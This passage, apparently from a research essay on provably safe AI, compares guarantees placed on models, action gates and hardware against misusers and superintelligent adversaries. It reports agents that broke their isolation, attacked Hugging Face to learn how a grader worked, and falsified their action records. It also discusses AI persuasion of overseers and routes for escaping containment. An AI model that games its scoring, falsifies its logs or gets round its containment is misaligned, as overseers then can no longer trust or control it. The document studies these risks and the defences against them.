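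They also fitted a smooth probability distribution to the toxic points and calculated how much of it lay above the threshold: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but on a test set it also raised the share of harmless texts blocked from about 6% to 59%. These percentages of coverage apply to a point drawn at random from a distribution fitted to past toxic texts. An attacker doesn't choose at random, so 90% coverage doesn't mean a 90% chance of stopping an attack.

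Kezins and colleagues state two larger limits. Their method gives exact answers about a classifier's last layer, but they did not verify the network that turns text into points, which is where a cleverly worded prompt would have its effect. A guarantee for every prompt would need a proof about those layers too. Their samples also covered only toxicity, so the certificates provide no assurance about weapons or any other harm.

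### Two claims about a DNA synthesiser

A rule about physical objects may be easier to state than a rule about text. A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA from a sequence of letters, and a designer might want to prove either of two things about it:

- The machine never makes a sequence on a given list of pathogens.
- The machine never makes anything harmful.

The claim about the list resembles the claim about the motors. An order is a string of letters and the list is finite, so a short program can compare them before the machine starts. Engineers could add near matches under a stated measure of similarity, and the rule would still be about form. They would also have to prove that the hardware prevents the machine from running an order that hasn't passed the check.

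The broader claim depends on what a molecule does inside a living body. A natural objection is that predicting the effects of an unfamiliar virus would require simulating a human body in detail, perhaps over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and simulating one would also require measurements of its initial state that nobody knows how to take. If a proof required such a simulation, nobody could produce one for a long time.

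Advocates of provable safety can reply that they proposed something narrower. Tegmark and Omohundro's example is a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and checking an order against a list doesn't require simulating bodies. This answers the objection for that example. But Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader rule against any sequence that could go into a pathogen, which brings back much of the difficulty, though not all, because a synthesiser can be built to refuse any sequence that can't be shown to be harmless. At the extreme, a synthesiser that makes only sequences on an approved list would be provably safe even against unknown pathogens, provided that the approved sequences are harmless alone and in combination, but it would be useless to anyone studying a new sequence.

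The narrower claim would still be worth proving, because nobody would have to guess what a customer intended. Its main weakness is that the list contains only what experts already know to be dangerous. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that AI might help people design variants of known pathogens that are more harmful or harder to detect, or agents that are mostly new. The better AI becomes at this, the less protection a list of known pathogens provides. Customers can also split an order between machines, and a proof about one machine doesn't cover what someone assembles from the products of several.

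### Allowing for everything a person might do

Guaranteed safe AI does not have to rely on guesses about people's intentions. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to handle Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can put a probability on, and to include too many possible effects rather than too few. For people, this suggests what computer scientists call nondeterminism, where the model lists the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. The proof about the motors already worked this way, since it allowed whoever was sending the orders to send any order at any time.

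A threat model that allows for more kinds of customer behaviour gives a stronger guarantee but lets a company sell less. For example, a company might sell three materials, A, B and C, that are dangerous only in combination. Under a threat model in which customers act alone, the company can prove itself safe by never selling all three to the same customer. If customers might pool their purchases, then once the company has sold A and B, even to different people, it can never sell C. If customers might also buy A and B from a competitor, the company can't sell C at all.

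Modelling what people might do, rather than how likely they are to do it, means that rare behaviour still counts. If one customer in a million is malicious, a model of the average customer will make almost any product look safe, but ten million customers will include about ten malicious ones.

For an AI system that answers questions, however, a set that includes everything a person might do is too large. Someone who learns to open a lock might burgle a house, so no useful answer about locks would pass. The designer has to narrow the claim. One option is to count only harm that the person could not have caused without the answer, which requires knowing what else was available to them. Another is to apply the proof to a physical step that the person can't avoid, such as synthesis, where few actions are possible.

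### What misusers can already do

Whether a misuser needs the hosted model depends on the kind of attack. Rescorla asks how much a lack of knowledge holds attackers back, and how much of that knowledge a model could supply. Knowledge seems not to be the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. Two physicists with doctorates once designed a plausible bomb from published literature, but getting the nuclear material is much harder. Many of the starting materials for chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, are easy to buy, but the laboratory work can be difficult and dangerous. Non-state groups have nevertheless made and used the nerve agent sarin.

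Rescorla cites evidence that models can already outperform experts at answering questions about biological laboratory technique, but this doesn't show that they help beginners do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference well within chance. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect on this measure. The result offers some reassurance about beginners using mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a current one.

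The evidence on computer attacks is more worrying. In 2026 Mozilla reported that Anthropic's model Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Anthropic reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major browser. This capability is again dual use, since Mozilla had early access and could repair the flaws in Firefox. According to Rescorla, researchers have already demonstrated similar capabilities with open-weight models.

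Open-weight models limit what a guarantee on a hosted model can achieve. Users can run them without filters and remove their refusals by further training, with little loss of ability. Nobody can recall the weights after publication. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, have historically been about six months to a year behind the leaders, though on some measurements the most recent ones compete on certain tasks. On those figures, even a perfect guarantee on the most advanced hosted model would keep a new capability from a well-funded attacker for about a year at most. That delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair software or tighten controls on materials. It would be longer for attackers who can't afford the hardware to run a large model.

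Competitors can also use hosted models to catch up through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing this without permission, and it counted more than three million exchanges by Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models. This is task splitting on a large scale. Each answer could be harmless, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have no reason to block any of them.

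### Controlling who can ask

Glukhov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, and use access controls and monitoring instead of relying on a filter to judge what a text means. With access controls, a locksmith could prove her occupation once and then ask whatever she liked about locks. Engineers could prove properties of such a system much more easily. For example, they could prove that the software never answers a restricted question without a valid credential, or that no credential receives more than a hundred such answers. The second proof would also fix k, the number of questions in the bound on leaked information, as long as each person holds one credential and nobody pools answers.

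They can't prove that the locksmith is honest, or that she hasn't lent her account to someone else. Monitoring may catch some of this by revealing a pattern across many requests that are harmless on their own, but it depends on linking those requests to one person. Anthropic reports that the companies distilling its models hid the source of their queries behind proxy networks and mixed those queries with innocuous ones. A determined group of misusers could do the same.

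Rescorla thinks it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users" by any method. He considers guardrails modestly effective for hosted models, but expects attackers to keep finding ways round them or, failing that, to turn to open-weight models. This is a judgement about present technology, not an impossibility proof, but better proofs about hosted models would do little to change it, since attackers could still use open-weight ones. For chemical and biological threats, he would put most of the defence in the physical world, by restricting precursor materials, watching for attempts to buy them, and trying to detect orders for dangerous synthesis. A synthesiser that provably refuses every sequence on a list would fit well into that plan, because it would work whether the customer had used a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

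## A superintelligent adversary: what would have to be proved

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that no AI system, however intelligent, can "do what is provably impossible". This is hard to dispute as a point of logic. The proof about the two motors on one shaft also holds against a superintelligence that can only send orders.

But the claim covers only machines that fit the proof's premises, and only the event that the proof rules out. Greater intelligence doesn't help an adversary defeat the theorem, but it is very useful for finding harmful actions that the specification permits. The superintelligence could start and stop the motors until one burned out, because the specification doesn't mention heat. A synthesiser that checks orders against a list of known pathogens would accept an order for a new pathogen that the superintelligence had designed.

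### Three kinds of limit

An engineer who calls an attack impossible may mean that logic rules it out, that it would take too much computation, or that nobody has the means to do it. Some of these limits hold up better than others as the attacker becomes more intelligent.

A logical or information-theoretic limit holds even against unlimited intelligence and computing power. The standard example is the one-time pad, a method of encryption. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the word STAY. They already share four random numbers between 0 and 25, say 7, 2, 19 and 13. Alice moves each letter that many places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z, and sends ZVTL. Bob moves the letters back.

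An eavesdropper who intercepts ZVTL gains nothing by trying all 26^4 (456,976) keys. The key 7, 2, 19, 13 gives STAY, the key 20, 10, 15, 7 gives FLEE, and every other four-letter string also has exactly one key that produces it. Alice chose the key at random, so all the keys are equally likely, and the intercepted text reveals only the length of the message.

The proof requires a key that is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. It also covers only secrecy, so Alice could not learn from it that she needs protection against tampering. An adversary who already knew that the message was STAY could replace ZVTL with MNXR in transit, and Bob would decrypt it as FLEE. Alice can guard against this with an authentication tag computed with a secret key. For some kinds of tag, cryptographers have proved that the chance of forgery is small even against an adversary with unlimited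 computing power.

Alice also needs numbers that nobody can predict, which physics can probably supply. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in a chaotic system, uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until the motion of large objects becomes unpredictable, and that no intelligence could remove this uncertainty by measuring more carefully. Unlike the theorem about the pad, this part of the guarantee depends on our physics being right.

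Computational limits are weaker. Most encryption in use applies a short key, often of 128 or 256 bits, to messages of almost any length. Once the message is much longer than the key, usually only one key turns the intercepted text into something readable, so an eavesdropper could find it by trying them all. The only obstacle is the amount of work. If a superintelligence could try 10^30 keys a second, trying all of them would take:

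- for 128-bit keys, 2^128 ÷ 10^30 ≈ 3.4 × 10^8 seconds, or about 11 years
- for 256-bit keys, 2^256 ÷ 10^30 ≈ 1.2 × 10^47 seconds, or about 4 × 10^39 years

The universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. A faster computer would run into limits on energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. If each guess erased one bit, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^18 joules, roughly Britain's annual electricity use. Trying every 256-bit key would take as much energy as the Sun emits in more than 10^22 years. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this limit, but nobody has built one that could do such a search.

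All these figures assume that the adversary can do no better than guess keys, so a new mathematical attack would invalidate them. In 1996 Lov Grover discovered that a quantum computer could search N keys in about √N steps. A 256-bit key would then take about 2^128 steps, which at 10^30 steps a second would cut the search from 10^47 seconds to roughly a decade. No quantum computer is anywhere near that fast, but Grover's discovery shows that a new idea can greatly shorten the search without any change to the key, and another idea might make the search unnecessary.

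Cryptographers usually prove conditional theorems, which state that a scheme is secure if some problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. If a superintelligence found a fast way to factor, the theorems that assume otherwise would still be true but would no longer guarantee security.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, doesn't fill this gap. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that the theory's hardness results are mainly about general methods, which solve every case of a problem as the cases grow. An adversary needs to solve only one case, which may have some regularity it can exploit. Cryptographers allow for this by assuming that randomly chosen cases are hard, but that assumption is unproved too. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns,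 even where extra computing power brings less and less. The best evidence that the standard ciphers are secure is that able people have tried for decades to break them and failed. This is reassuring about human attackers, but a superintelligence might find an attack they missed.

Practical limits are the weakest because they stop only an attacker who lacks money, staff, time, an accomplice or knowledge of a bug. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a report that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. There are a hundred million possible eight-digit codes, but an attacker who thought about how people choose codes might have tried that one first.

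Greater intelligence weakens practical limits, because a more intelligent attacker finds bugs sooner, gets more out of a budget and persuades more people. It weakens a computational limit only if a faster method exists for the attacker to find. It doesn't weaken a logical limit, although the attacker may find a way around it.

Provable safety can be understood as an attempt to replace practical limits with logical ones, but Tegmark and Omohundro's design only partly does this. Their provable contracts may rely on cryptographic signatures, which prove who authorised something. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, so an adversary with unlimited computing power could generate candidates until one passed. Forgery is therefore only computationally infeasible, and calling it "provably impossible" is too strong until someone proves that the underlying problem is hard.

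Tegmark and Omohundro call for precise formal models of the hardware, the adversary's capabilities, and the outcomes that people would and would not accept. Nobody can list a superintelligence's strategies, so modeling its capabilities means listing its channels, which are every wire, shared service and person through which it could affect anything. The proof must hold for every possible sequence of signals on those channels, with any hardness assumptions stated separately. People are the most difficult channel to model, and a cautious designer would assume that anyone who reads the AI's messages might do whatever their permissions allow.

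### A ladder of capabilities

Two RAND researchers have worked through a small example of such a threat model. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, imagine an AI called AIvan that is trying to intercept a message from Alice to Bob. They give it greater and greater abilities, starting with the discovery of stored keys and ending with the invention of new physics. In response, Alice and Bob add defences in layers:

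1. They move the keys offline.
2. They shield their equipment in Faraday cages, which block radio signals.
3. They switch to post-quantum encryption, which cryptographers believe a quantum computer could not break.
4. They fall back on a one-time pad made from true randomness.

The first two defences impose practical limits, post-quantum encryption imposes a computational one, and the pad imposes a logical one. New physics might let AIvan see through the shielding or predict the random numbers, but it could not let AIvan decrypt a message without seeing or predicting the key.

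AIvan could also try to talk Alice or Bob into revealing the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as "side channels", routes that bypass a security protocol. They hypothesise that persuasion is uncertain and likely to expose the AI that attempts it, and suggest making it harder by requiring several people to authorise an action or by splitting a secret between them. For a six-digit code, one person could hold a random six-digit number and another the number that must be added to it to give the code (dropping any seventh digit). Either number alone reveals nothing about the code, so AIvan has to persuade both people.

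As with redundant components, adding people helps most if they give in independently. If each of five people independently had a 10% chance of giving in, all five would give in once in 100,000 attempts. But if there were also a 1% chance that the AI finds a trick that works on everyone, such as a convincing forged order, the overall chance would never fall below 1%, however many people were added.

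Vermeer and Heitzenrater conclude that safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits "might deny, delay, and expose" hostile actions even by a superintelligence. They expect each defence to force the adversary to use time, energy or computing power and to give people a chance to notice and respond. They present this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim that any system would be invulnerable.

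*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their work, objects that many of these safeguards have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet malware reached computers that were cut off from the internet, and people can be tricked into revealing what encryption protects. These failures show how often real systems depart from the premises of theorems, though they don't refute the theorems themselves. The commentary also argues that repeated security reviews could take years, which people might not have if AI improved quickly, and that weapons, water supplies and power stations would need protection.

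The objection about scale seems to me the most serious. Alice and Bob have one message to protect, and they know what counts as failure. Someone defending a country against a superintelligence has to protect far more systems and may not know which of them matters. And delay helps the defenders only if they can use the time, which a superintelligence may use better.

### What systems could do in 2026

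Present AI systems give only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, but that bound rose quickly during 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on "ranges", which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in six of ten attempts and completed a second range that no model had solved before.

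Neither network had active defenders, so AISI built a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times out of twelve, so its true success rate could be as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months developing the range, and its chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," as quoted in Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

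The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but nobody, human or AI, responding to alarms, and one standard Windows defence was turned off. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

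Before Zero Energy, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, and newer models then beat that trend. AISI does not treat the trend as a forecast. But if it continued, a defence that took two years to build would face AI systems that could complete tasks about 34 times as long as the best systems could when the work began. This is a good reason not to design a defence around the abilities of current models.

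AI systems can also be more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader and measured how far their views moved on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters didn't improve significantly after being coached with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

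The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that an AI's human overseers could be protected by software that engineers have proved never passes on more than 50 words every 90 seconds. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and a superintelligence might do more with 50 words.

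The experiments are only indirect evidence about overseers. The participants discussed policy for a few minutes and had little to lose by changing their minds. A guard who knows that an AI may try to manipulate him, and who would lose his job for releasing a code, might be much harder to persuade. But an AI could spend months trying to persuade him.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had managed to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files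 within days, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, not to seize power, although many had mistakenly received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check they expected, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

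The agents divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a real example of the problem that makes Tegmark and Omohundro distrust any evidence weaker than a proof. METR's figures are uncertain because the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents, and their data left out a small part of the activity.

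To prove that the agents were isolated, OpenAI would have had to show that nothing one agent did could change anything another agent saw. The proof would have to cover every service the agents shared, including the one they communicated through, which nobody had designed to keep its users apart.

AISI disclosed a similar incident from one of its own routine tests, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

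The proofs assume a stronger adversary than any of these systems. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and the agents at OpenAI, some of which ran on it, attacked a company because of a mistaken belief and left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. A superintelligence might not act on a mistaken belief or leave such a record. A proof against it has to cover every action open to it, including those that no current system has tried. A successful attack by a current model shows that a defence is inadequate, but failed attacks by every current model don't show that it would stop a stronger one. This evidence is mainly about practical limits, which have weakened a great deal in a year. It is much less informative about whether the mathematical problems behind modern ciphers are hard.

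### What a human misuser inherits

A person who rents or downloads a strong model gains many of its advantages. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI also found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as a closed model released less than seven months before it. If the gap stays this small, people will be able to download a model as capable as the Astra models during 2027.

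A misuser who has the model also has its speed and persistence. At $168 a run, the $10 million budget that RAND assigns to a leading state-sponsored group would pay for about 60,000 runs like those on Zero Energy. With enough hardware, a misuser can also run hundreds of cooperating copies, whereas RAND's most capable attackers need a thousand people. Misusers can get the model's persuasive ability too, since Hackenburg and colleagues tested commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT. None of this speeds up physical steps such as growing a virus.

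Deterrence changes less between a superintelligent adversary and a human misuser. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that neither moral emotions nor the law need restrain an AGI, while most people fear prison. But punishing someone requires knowing who did it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. A misuser whose attack looks like the work of a rogue AI may therefore have less to fear.

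A company may give its own AI system access to its code, its data and perhaps the software that monitors the system, while an outsider with an equally capable model still has to break in. A defender can also often guess what a human attacker such as a thief or terrorist wants, but a misaligned AI might want almost anything. The agents at OpenAI, for example, attacked a company over a test score.

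The last difference is whether people can recover after a defence fails. They usually survive a cyberattack and repair the flaw. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. If a superintelligence took control, people might be unable to correct the mistake. A misuser could also cause irreversible harm, for example with an engineered pandemic or a coup, but most misuse leaves defenders able to try again.

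A proof against misuse therefore can't assume that the attacker has only human skill. For several rows of the table below, it must cover almost the same class of adversaries as a proof against a superintelligence.

| | Human misuser without AI | Superintelligent adversary | Misuser with a strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A particular harm, often predictable | Unknown; may include disabling any safeguard | Unchanged, though the AI may choose harmful means |
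| Number of attempts | Limited by money and patience | Limited by computing power | As many as the budget allows |
| Speed | Human | Far beyond human, except in physical steps | That of the AI, with the same exception |
| Deterrence | Often works | May not work at all | Works less well if blame is unclear |
| Access from inside | Only for insiders | Likely from the start, if people deploy it | Not inherited |
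| Coordination between copies | None; accomplices may quarrel or inform | Potentially very close | Inherited, up to the available hardware |
| Ability to manipulate overseers | That of a skilled person at best | Unknown, at least that of present AI | Inherited, at the level of the AI |
| Learning from a first failure | Usually possible | Perhaps impossible | Usually possible, except after irreversible harm |

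## Where the guarantee is placed: the model, the gate or the infrastructure

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and wants to be sure that no money goes to a stranger. It could try to prove any of three things:

- The model never asks for a payment to a stranger.
- The payment program rejects every such request, whatever the model does.
- Nobody can break into the bank's payment systems, with or without the agent.

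A proof about the model limits what the model does, and therefore what anyone who can only send it prompts can do with it. Someone with a copy of the weights can get around the proof by retraining the copy into a different model that the proof doesn't cover. The payment program is a gate, and a proof about it constrains the agent whether the agent is misaligned, mistaken or obeying a dishonest clerk. But a thief with his own copy of the model can ignore the gate and attack the bank's computers directly. Stopping him takes a proof about the bank's infrastructure. That proof holds whichever AI he uses, but it protects only the systems it covers, so he may attack another bank instead.

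### Proofs about the model

Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily, and they expect that powerful deployed systems will mostly not be neural networks. A network would learn a task, and AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. The network might write the code itself, or another AI might study its neurons and extract the algorithm. They argue that networks are better than other programs at learning, but not at running a known algorithm.

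They also see a difficulty with having a network translate what it has learned into code. A system that can do this for everything it has learned may already have to be an AGI, and by then it might be too late. There may also be no simple algorithm to extract. Some of what a network has learned could be millions of small regularities, and code that reproduced them all might be as hard to verify as the network.

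Moon and Varshney (2026) argue in *Containment Verification* that no safety method applied to the model itself gives a guarantee for every case. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tried, and training, they say, gives at best a guarantee over an assumed range of inputs. Their claim is a classification of current methods, not a theorem, and verified code extracted from a network would be an exception if anyone could produce it. Their own proof covers the software around the model.

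### Containment verification

A language model produces only text. An agent framework is a program that turns this text into actions, such as reading a file or using a tool. Moon and Varshney treat this framework as the gate and try to prove that it never carries out a forbidden action.

Moon and Varshney write the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer normally gives each procedure a body, the instructions that determine what it returns. Moon and Varshney represent the AI as a procedure with no body and declare only the type of its result, which is a list of the forms an action can take. The procedure could therefore return any value of that type, and the proof fails if even one would break a rule. Since the proof assumes nothing else about how the AI chooses, it holds for a random number generator and for a superintelligence.

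They describe the gate as a machine in state s. It receives an action a, produces an event e, and moves to a new state s′. The event is what the gate does, such as opening a file, and a rejected action produces an event with no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy.

The proof uses two machines of this kind, a simple abstract one that serves as the specification and a concrete one that models the real program. It requires two facts:

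- Whatever actions the abstract machine receives, each of its steps satisfies its policy.
- The two machines start in matching states, and every step the concrete machine can take matches a step of the abstract machine on the same action. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

The theorem is that every step of the concrete machine satisfies its policy, whatever chooses the actions. The abstract and concrete machines start out matched, and if they are given the same actions, they stay matched after each step. Every abstract step is safe, so every concrete step is too.

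Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework with four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. If the workspace is /work and the agent asks for /home/passwords, the gate does not carry out the request.

Language models wrote most of the specification and proof. The model that wrote the safety property could not see PocketFlow's code, because otherwise it might have defined safety as whatever the code already did. Moon and Varshney tested two small agent programs, each with and without this restriction. Dafny accepted every final proof and took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through a program. They also sabotaged each proof in two ways and confirmed that Dafny then rejected it.

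One of those accepted proofs was worthless. The agent could read only documents on an approved list, but the template for the safety property had a field for approved tools and none for documents. When the language model could see the code, it identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls permanently empty. Dafny then proved that every tool call on the list was approved, which is true of any empty list. The proof also passed the sabotage tests. When the model could not see the code, it used the tool fields to represent documents and produced a meaningful proof.

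The rule about files shows how a meaningful proof can still fail to provide the intended protection. Under the published lemma, a path is permitted if it starts with the workspace's path. If the check only compares text, /work/../home/passwords is permitted, even though most operating systems treat the two dots as a move up one level, which leads out of the workspace. Other code could resolve the dots first, but then the guarantee would also depend on that code.

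Moon and Varshney state several limits to their theorem. The most important is an assumption they call effect exclusivity, which means that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the gate. The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages through a shared service in July 2026 had found the kind of route that this assumption excludes. The theorem also does not cover operating system bugs, hardware faults or information that leaks through timing.

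The guarantee also depends on how much the gate permits. If one permitted action is "run any command", a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions rules out almost nothing. The policy also can't cover the meaning of what the agent writes, so an agent that is allowed to send messages can lie in them. A gate like this could stop a superintelligence from deleting a file itself, but not from persuading an employee to delete it.

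### Two gates for extreme adversaries

Moon and Varshney's method assumes nothing about the AI's intelligence. Two other papers assume an adversary far cleverer than people. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) places a gate between an AI and machinery such as a self-driving car. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places one between a language model and the actions it takes on a computer.

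| | Containment verification | Governable AI | Agent guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed adversary | Anything that can choose an action of the permitted types | An AI that wants catastrophe and knows every flaw in the system, but attacks only through software and networks | A superhuman language model that knows the rules and how the checker works |
| Response to a forbidden action | Does nothing | Substitutes a safe action, or does nothing | Blocks it |
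| Trusted base | The policy; Dafny and its compiler; the code that reads the model's output | The rules; the module that applies them; the operating system; a security chip; the signing keys | The rules; the translator; the solver; the stored record of the system's state |
| Kind of proof | Checked by machine, for a model of the program | Written by hand, assuming that the module works | Written by hand, assuming that the translation is faithful |

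In Wang and colleagues' car, the AI sends its commands to a rule enforcement module on a separate computer. If the AI orders a sharper turn than the rules allow at the current speed, the module reduces the steering angle to the permitted maximum. People sign the rules on an offline computer with a private key that never leaves a chip in a USB stick. A rule change can require several signatures. When the car's computer starts, a security chip checks the signatures on the operating system and the module, and refuses to load altered versions.

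The proof assumes that some set of rules makes every command acceptable once the module has corrected it, and that the module applies the rules correctly. It then shows that the signatures guarantee the use of the approved module and rules. Most of the safety therefore comes from the assumptions. The proof also assumes that two different files never have the same hash, the short digest that people sign. This can't be literally true, because there are far more possible files than hashes. As with other signature schemes, security depends on such matches being too hard to compute, so the adversary must have finite computing power, even though Wang and colleagues credit it with "infinite intelligence".

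A valid signature shows that the operating system is the approved version, but that version may still have bugs. The prototype runs on Linux, and Moon and Varshney mention a serious Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in 2026. If the AI knew of a flaw it could trigger through its connection to the module, it could attack after the computer had started, even if every signature was valid.

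Wang and colleagues tested the module by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plan routes across grids with blocked squares. On its own, the model succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 grids, 70% on 5×5 and 10% on 7×7. When the module rejected illegal moves and let the model try again, it always succeeded. This tested the module against mistakes rather than attacks. In separate tests, the prototype refused to load a module or rules file that the researchers had altered, and it prevented another program from opening the car's controls. These attacks were more obvious than the ones their assumed adversary would try.

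Wu and colleagues' gate keeps track of what the agent has already done. The model has to state each action in a fixed format, which a simple program translates into logic. A solver then looks for a contradiction between the action, the current state and the safety rules. Suppose the rules cap total payments at 500 a day and the agent tries to send 600 as three payments of 200. The first two bring the total to 400, and the gate blocks the third because it would bring the total to 600. The agent can't raise the cap, because this requires a privilege level of 10 and the agent's level is 1.

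The safety proof has the same form as the one about the two motors. The initial state is safe, and the gate either blocks an action or confirms that the next state is safe, so every state is safe. But as Wu and colleagues describe it, the solver checks whether an action can be consistent with the rules, and it would be safer to check whether the action could break them. The two checks give the same result only if the action's description fully determines its outcome. If a payment order could leave out the recipient, the solver might fill in an approved one and accept the order. Wu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every action has a single, known result, which is reasonable for adding up payments but would not be for most actions in the physical world.

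In their payment tests, the gate blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate payment for all five models that produced valid attempts. When they used a language model as the judge instead, its accuracy ranged from 43% to 100%. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, while the judge took about 15 seconds, but the solver's figure excludes the other steps.

They also ordered Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to get confidential data out of a company's internal network. The rules let an agent read the data from inside the network, but then barred it from connecting to the internet. The model read the data at its sixth step, looked for a way out, and gave up after the twelfth. Wu and colleagues call these experiments illustrations, not representative benchmarks, and acknowledge that their gate proves only that no action breaks a stated rule. None of the five rules in this test limits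 what the agent may show to the employee who gave the order, so if it could display the data to him, he could copy it down and take it out of the building.

Containment verification has the best proof of the three designs because a machine checked it, but the proof covers a tiny program. The other two designs are meant for larger systems, and their guarantees depend more on assumptions.

### Chips that run only certified code

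These gates don't restrain someone who runs the model without one. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is provably compliant hardware, which checks every program before running it. Running a model requires chips, so the same check applies to a terrorist who has downloaded the weights and to an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's data centre.

What a program would have to prove depends on the chip's specification. A chip that demanded proof that a model would never help to make a weapon would refuse nearly every current model, because nobody can supply that proof. But several of the uses that Tegmark and Omohundro suggest require no proof about the model's behaviour:

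- Expiry dates: a program stops working after a set date, which the chip checks against a built-in clock.
- Geofencing: the chip works only in permitted places, according to a built-in GPS receiver.
- Tokens: the chip needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep computing. A regulator could issue them to an approved project, which would distribute them to its machines.
- A kill switch: the tokens expire soon after issue, so the regulator can shut down every system that depends on them by issuing no more.

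They compare the kill switch to the way scientists have bred dangerous bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape the laboratory.

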